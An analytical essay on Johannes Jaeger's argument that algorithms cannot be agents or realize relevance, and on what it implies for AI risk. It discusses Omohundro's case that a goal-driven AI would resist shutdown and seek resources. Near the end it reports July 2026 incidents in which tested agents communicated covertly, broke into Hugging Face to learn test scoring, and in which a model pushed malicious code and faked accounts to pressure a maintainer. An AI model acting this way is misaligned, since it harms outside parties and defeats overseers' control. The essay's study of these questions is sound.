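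Jaeger and colleagues claim that no algorithm can completely capture this process, because it is "impredicative and co-constructive". Something is impredicative if its definition refers to a whole that it belongs to. Here the organism's goals help determine what counts as an affordance, and the affordances help determine the goals, so neither comes first. "Co-constructive" means that the goals and affordances also bring each other into being as the organism goes along.

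The circularity alone can't rule out an algorithm. Programs handle circular definitions by recursion, as the work on Rosen's equations showed, and many revise their plans as circumstances change. The argument therefore depends mostly on the second word. If genuinely new goals and affordances keep appearing, no description written in advance will cover them all. That may well be true, but a program that interacts with the world doesn't need a complete description of everything it will ever meet, any more than the hiker does. And even if no algorithm can *completely* capture how organisms find what is relevant, one might still do it well enough to be better than people at most things.

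Jaeger is also unclear about whether algorithms fail at the problem of relevance or never face it. He calls the problem notoriously intractable for AI, but a few lines later writes that it doesn't exist in the world of algorithms. These claims conflict, because a system can't do badly at a problem it never faces. Jaeger and colleagues take the second view. *Varieties of agency* (Gangopadhyay, Knappik and Puusepp, 2025), an editorial on the collection of articles that includes the 2024 paper, similarly says the claim is that artificial systems have no problem of relevance to solve.

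The two statements are consistent if people solve the problem for the machine. Jaeger told Brain Inspired that real-world tasks are so hard for AI because somebody has to "pre code" what is relevant. This claim is much more useful because it implies that AI should do badly wherever nobody has done that preparation.

### Research, mathematics and driving

Mathematics is an awkward test because Jaeger already grants that algorithms can produce long proofs. He can accept that AI systems solved long-open problems in 2026 without giving up anything in that paper. Roli and colleagues less cautiously used mathematics as an example of something that algorithmic search doesn't fully capture. They quoted Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, on stumbling around a dark room until he found the light switch, and wrote that each such insight "is not algorithmic". But proofs that mathematicians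 have failed to find for decades usually require new ideas as well as patience, and AI systems have now found some of these proofs. Being implicit in the axioms doesn't distinguish them from Wiles's proof, since the same can be said of every proof.

Problems with no clear path to the answer are a better test of what Jaeger still maintains. Suppose a program has to find out why a new material keeps cracking. It chooses the experiments, draws the conclusions, and reaches the right answer with fewer experiments than human experts need.

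Choosing an experiment means judging which of many possible explanations deserve attention, so this would look very much like working out what matters. Jaeger could point out that people, not the program, chose the task, decided that the research was worth doing, and defined success. He could also say that a task with a measure of success belongs to a small world by definition. But then the experts would be in a small world too, as are many scientists in their ordinary work.

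Such a result would be compatible with Jaeger's claim that machines don't find their own problems in the first place. But it would count against his claim that algorithms cannot compete with people at ill-defined tasks, since the program would have had to decide for itself what to look into.

In his 2023 blog post, Jaeger wrote that algorithms remain stuck in their small worlds even when they move around the large one in robot hardware, and that this is "exactly why self-driving cars are such a tricky business". Self-driving cars did prove difficult. In early 2021 Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, ran cars without drivers in about fifty square miles of suburban Phoenix, with a large support staff. But by 2025 it was selling driverless rides in several American cities, including San Francisco and Los Angeles, where cars meet cyclists, roadworks and people who step into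 the street without looking.

Jaeger could reasonably reply that people still do some of the framing, because Waymo maps its service areas in detail and its cars can request advice from remote staff in confusing situations. But the cars have to handle most unexpected events without help, in a fraction of a second. If city traffic is a large world, then programs can cope with at least one large world. To argue that it is a small world instead, Jaeger would need to explain how to tell which tasks are small before machines succeed at them.

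### What evidence would change his mind?

The neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro makes a similar but more general complaint in *The Mimicry Trap*. He says people decide beforehand that some kind of being can't be intelligent, then reclassify its intelligent behavior as imitation. Gilestro, who studies insects, sees the same pattern in how people treat bees. Bumblebees that had watched another bee roll a ball to a target for a reward later rolled the closest ball, even though the bee they watched had used one farther away. Skeptics attribute such flexibility to simple reflexes.

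Gilestro's main target among critics of AI is the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who grants LLMs a kind of agency but denies them intelligence. Gilestro also criticizes the "stochastic parrots" view, with which Jaeger aligned himself in 2023, and this criticism seems to fit "algorithmic mimicry" too. Gilestro proposes asking skeptics what a machine would have to do before they stopped calling it mimicry. They must name something testable, apply the same standard to people and animals, and commit to that standard before the results come in.

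Jaeger told Brain Inspired that saying "never" is dangerous, but that he says it because relevance realization is "logically inconsistent with the design of those machines". He added that this isn't an empirical argument. Such arguments can be sound. Mathematicians, for example, have proved without experiments that certain problems have no algorithm. But Jaeger's argument has two faulty steps. It doesn't follow from the fact that uses can't be listed that no algorithm can find them, and it doesn't follow from the regress that no trained system can avoid it.

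Roli and colleagues consider a related objection, that we may be unable to tell by observation whether something is a true agent or a very good imitation. They admit that people are easily fooled. At the Exploratorium, a science museum in San Francisco, a dot of red light used to slip away whenever visitors tried to touch it. It seemed to do this on purpose, but it was only responding to their movements through simple feedback. Roli and colleagues reply that their theory of agency also explains how organisms maintain and repair themselves, which is a reason to accept the theory that doesn't depend on how agents behave.

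That reply suggests how Jaeger could pass Gilestro's test, at least for agency. He could agree to call a machine an agent when it makes its own working parts and keeps itself going. Engineers could test for this, bacteria and people already meet the standard, and Jaeger has in effect committed himself to it in print. Gilestro would have little reason to object, since he accepts that there is reasonable doubt about autonomous agency in machines and says that a basic language model has no goals of its own. But he would ask why something must make its own parts to be *intelligent*. Jaeger's answer was supposed to be that only a living thing can work out what matters in an open-ended situation, but machines already do a good deal of that.

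## If AI lacks agency in Jaeger's sense, is it less dangerous?

Jaeger thinks AI is dangerous, but he doesn't expect it to escape human control. In the mimicry paper, Jaeger calls artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in general intelligence, "an unrealistic myth". His reason comes mostly from his account of embodiment. Apart from using electricity and taking up space, a program can affect the physical world in two ways. It can influence the person using it, or it can move hardware such as a robot's arm. Both require interfaces that people supply. He infers that AI will depend on people to mediate its effects for the foreseeable future, and that an unaligned AGI "running free" outside the computing environment people prepared for it is extremely unlikely. (An AI system is unaligned if what it pursues conflicts with what people want.)

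Jaeger would rather people worried about how narrow AI affects human behavior. Narrow AI is AI without general intelligence, which for him includes LLMs. His main fear is that people will hand decisions to machines that have no judgment and can't take responsibility. He described this to Sheffield as a reverse centaur, a horse's head on human legs, in which the computer uses the person. An example would be a warehouse worker whose route and pace are set by software that reports her when she stops.

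Jaeger also complains that AI agents produce software and scientific papers that nobody can trust. He told Sheffield that almost all submissions to computer science conferences now contain made-up references. He gave no source for this, and it is surely an exaggeration, though invented references are a real problem.

### What he wants done

Jaeger writes that alignment should mean fitting powerful tools to human needs, mostly by political and social means, rather than people adapting to machines that surpass them. Alignment researchers also want to fit AI to people, so their disagreement with him is about how much of the problem is technical. If AI were an ordinary tool, people could agree on what they wanted and engineers could build it. But the developers of an LLM can't write the behavior they want directly into billions of weights. They have to train the model and then test whether it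 learned what they intended, and sometimes it hasn't.

Jaeger does give designers one large task, to make algorithms clearly distinguishable from real agents. He quotes Dennett, who compared programs that pass for human with forged banknotes and said that counterfeit people are "at least as serious". Jaeger agrees and calls regulation urgent. The proposal is sensible and doesn't depend on his theory of life, since someone who believed that chatbots were agents would still want to know whether she was talking to one.

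He also insists that responsibility stays with people, because only they have agency. This would stop a company from blaming its software, but it doesn't settle which people are responsible when an AI agent causes harm. The candidates include the company that trained the model, the firm that deployed it and the customer who wrote its instructions. Jaeger told Sheffield that people need to think much harder about this, but he didn't propose a rule.

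More generally, Jaeger wants technology to slow down. He says that interfering in a complex system always has unintended consequences, so people should test each step before taking the next. He suspects that only a major breakdown will persuade enough people to do this. Many people who fear superintelligence also want to slow down, so they and Jaeger could support some of the same laws for different reasons.

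Jaeger thinks fear of catastrophic AI risks competes for attention with fear of present harms, but the evidence for this is weak. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about catastrophic risks made participants more worried about those risks, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Legislators and funders face tighter limits on time and money than survey participants do, so Jaeger could still be right about them.

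### Superintelligence as a salvation myth

Jaeger also attributes belief in superintelligence to an outlook he calls techno-transcendentalism. In his 2023 blog essay, he says this whole outlook rests on the assumption behind Deutsch's conjecture, that everything physical is computable. If that were true, a mind would be a kind of program, and engineers might one day improve it, copy it or keep it running forever.

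He compares this outlook with the medieval Catholic story of salvation. In December 2025, he and a co-host, ElleJay, ran a workshop on the comparison at a hackers' congress in Germany. The workshop's abstract, *Tech-Transcendentalism as Hypermodern Myth and Neofeudal Ideology* (Chaos Computer Club, 2025), describes a story in which the world is about to collapse and superintelligent machines take the place of God. Believers who handle the machines properly will upload their minds, live forever and conquer the galaxy. According to the abstract, this story hides a plan for a feudal society in which a few billionaires take all the benefits and expect to survive the coming crises without everyone else. It appeals to other people because they are also frightened of the future and want to believe a hopeful story.

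In his conversation with Sheffield, Jaeger emphasized the influence of money. He said rich sponsors favor thinkers who promise control over nature, very long lives and minds in the cloud, and that this shapes which ideas get attention. He thinks many of the believers are sincerely deluded and some are anxious, and he did not accuse them of bad intentions.

This fits some people in the technology industry, who say they hope to upload their minds or live forever. But the abstract badly misrepresents "doomers", the people who expect superintelligence to end in catastrophe, when it says they welcome human extinction because they see humanity as a stage on the way to something better. A few technologists hold that view, but the best-known doomers, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, want to stop superintelligence because they think it would kill everyone.

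Others in the debate also call their opponents religious. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race* (2026) quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants AI to develop quickly, calling the doomers' movement an "apocalypse cult". Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* replies to the philosopher Émile Torres, whose critique resembles Jaeger's. It points out that atheists have long looked for meaning and hope in improving this world, and finds nothing sinister in that. This fairly answers the charge of religion, but it doesn't address Jaeger's complaint about who benefits.

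Neither charge bears on whether machines can be agents. Even if every investor in AI secretly hoped to live forever and rule everyone else, an artificial agent would be no harder to build. And if Jaeger is right that no program can be an agent, the people who disagree with him may still be honest and generous. Their motives are a good reason to check their forecasts carefully, as one would check a tobacco company's research, but not a reason to dismiss the forecasts unchecked.

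One could raise the same doubt about Jaeger. He told Sheffield that people sometimes attack him for building a philosophy around the world he wants to live in. He answers that of course he does, since he wouldn't want to build a world he didn't want to live in. That motive doesn't make his philosophy false either.

### Can people lose control of something that wants nothing?

Jaeger told Sheffield that computers won't try to take over the world, because they have no self, will or motivation. But people can lose control of a program that has no motives and can do very little. In 1988, a graduate student named Robert Morris released a small program that copied itself from one computer to another. It spread much faster than he had intended and disrupted thousands of machines, a sizable share of the internet at the time.

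Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) explains why a more capable program could be harder to stop. He imagined a robot built only to play chess well. If it can reason about its own situation, it has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't win games while it is off. It also has a reason to acquire more computing power, which would help it play better. Omohundro warned that without special precautions it would try to break into other machines. Nobody has to give it a desire to survive or gain power, because both help it achieve the goal it already has.

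Connor Leahy, who runs an AI safety company, made the same argument on the podcast Clearer Thinking. He said that energy, intelligence and knowledge of one's surroundings help with almost any goal, so a very intelligent system will by default disempower other intelligent beings that get in its way.

The argument works equally well if the goal came from a programmer. A chess program, for example, will take its opponent's queen because that helps it win, even though it doesn't care about winning. Jaeger grants that algorithms can have purposes and a degree of autonomy, which is all the argument requires.

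But Leahy's "by default" is too strong. The argument depends on the system pursuing its goal single-mindedly and in a wide range of situations. Designers can try to give a system limited goals or train it to accept correction. Omohundro's reasoning shows that an imposed goal can be dangerous, but not how often one will be.

Jaeger's best reply would draw on his argument about relevance. To resist being switched off, a chess-playing robot has to notice that a hand moving toward the switch matters to its chess. Jaeger denies that algorithms can work out what matters in situations nobody prepared them for. If he is right, they would miss many of the threats and opportunities that Omohundro describes. But then AI would be safe because it was incompetent, whatever the source of its goals. That is much less comforting, because AI systems have become a good deal better at open-ended tasks, as self-driving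 cars have shown.

Jaeger's biology offers limited reassurance. An organism has to work to stay alive and a program doesn't, so we have no reason to expect every program to protect itself as every bacterium does. If an AI system resists being shut down, the cause must lie in its training, its instructions or the task. Developers can look for these causes and try to remove them.

### A biologist's contrast with the opposite conclusion

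Someone can accept most of Jaeger's contrast between organisms and machines and be more worried about AI as a result. *Modelling the Threat from AI* (Hossaini, 2025), published in the biology journal *Organisms*, defines an agent as a system that reproduces itself and captures the energy it needs to keep going. The definition comes from the biologist Stuart Kauffman, one of Jaeger's co-authors. Hossaini agrees that present AI systems pursue only goals that people assign. He also considers a sudden explosion of machine intelligence biologically implausible, because he thinks intelligence alone gives a machine no motive to act.

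Evolution produced agency in bacteria and slime molds long before it produced much intelligence. Hossaini therefore thinks engineers could create agency in fairly stupid machines well before anyone builds a superintelligence. He cites a crude robot from 1998 whose simple neural network learned to avoid obstacles and identify objects. Its poor vision and limited movement helped by simplifying the problem. If such a machine could also make its own replacements, he argues, it could spread like smallpox or zebra mussels and do widespread harm without being clever.

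To prevent this, Hossaini proposes engineering standards that limit a machine's ability to draw energy directly from its environment. He also suggests auditing the energy use of digital systems for signs of emerging agents and adapting containment methods from epidemiology.

A robot that makes its own replacements would be very hard to build, and Hossaini gives no evidence that anyone is close to doing so. His energy rule also covers the wrong systems. It would apply to a harmless solar-powered weather station but not to a software agent running in a data center on electricity that somebody else pays for.

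Still, Hossaini and Jaeger agree that a real artificial agent would be dangerous. Jaeger told Sheffield that people would have to treat an intelligent one as a being, not a machine, and asked whether it wouldn't be a really bad idea to make one smarter than ourselves. But unlike Hossaini, he considers such an agent a remote prospect, and he takes much more comfort from its absence.

### Two incidents in July 2026

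Jaeger's other reason for comfort was that programs stay in the environments people prepare for them. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, an outside company's platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

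The second incident happened the same month, during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted. The testers had given the model internet access, and its safeguards against hacking were off.

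These incidents count heavily against Jaeger's claim that people mediate what algorithms do. People did mediate in one sense, since they built the networks, set the tasks and ran the tests. But his forecast about AI "running free" needs a stronger kind of mediation, in which a person stands between the program and its effects and can stop them. Nobody was doing that when the agents attacked Hugging Face, although the people who set up the tests are still responsible for what the agents did.

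Jaeger's forecast still stands if read literally, because it was about AGI and none of these systems is an AGI by his definition. But he based it on the claim that programs depend on people to affect the world, and that dependence gave much less protection than he expected. His conversations with Sheffield and Brain Inspired both came out before METR and the institute published their findings, so they don't show how he would explain those findings.

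Jaeger could fairly point out that the agents' goals still look imposed. METR found that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. One would expect this from systems that people had set to do well on a test, and it requires no will to survive and no aims of their own. But it also fits Omohundro's argument, because knowing how a test is scored helps an agent score well. The agents broke into another company's systems to get information that mattered only because people had given them a test.

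The British test also offers Jaeger some support. The institute replayed the scenario and told Mythos 5 that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often, although when asked separately it often said that such an attack would be harmful. Jaeger could say that the model reproduces moral language without anything mattering to it. He may be right, but the mismatch isn't strong evidence about agency, because people also do things they say are wrong. It is better evidence that a model's answers to questions are an unreliable guide to its safety. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much they had improved.

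The fake accounts are also a problem for Jaeger's proposal to prevent counterfeit people through laws and good design. He assumed that the counterfeiters would be humans, but here a program invented the people itself while carrying out a task. A company can label its chatbot, but the label doesn't help if the chatbot can open an account under a human name. To enforce the rule that Jaeger and Dennett want, developers would first have to make their systems reliably follow it, which is a large part of what alignment researchers are trying to do.
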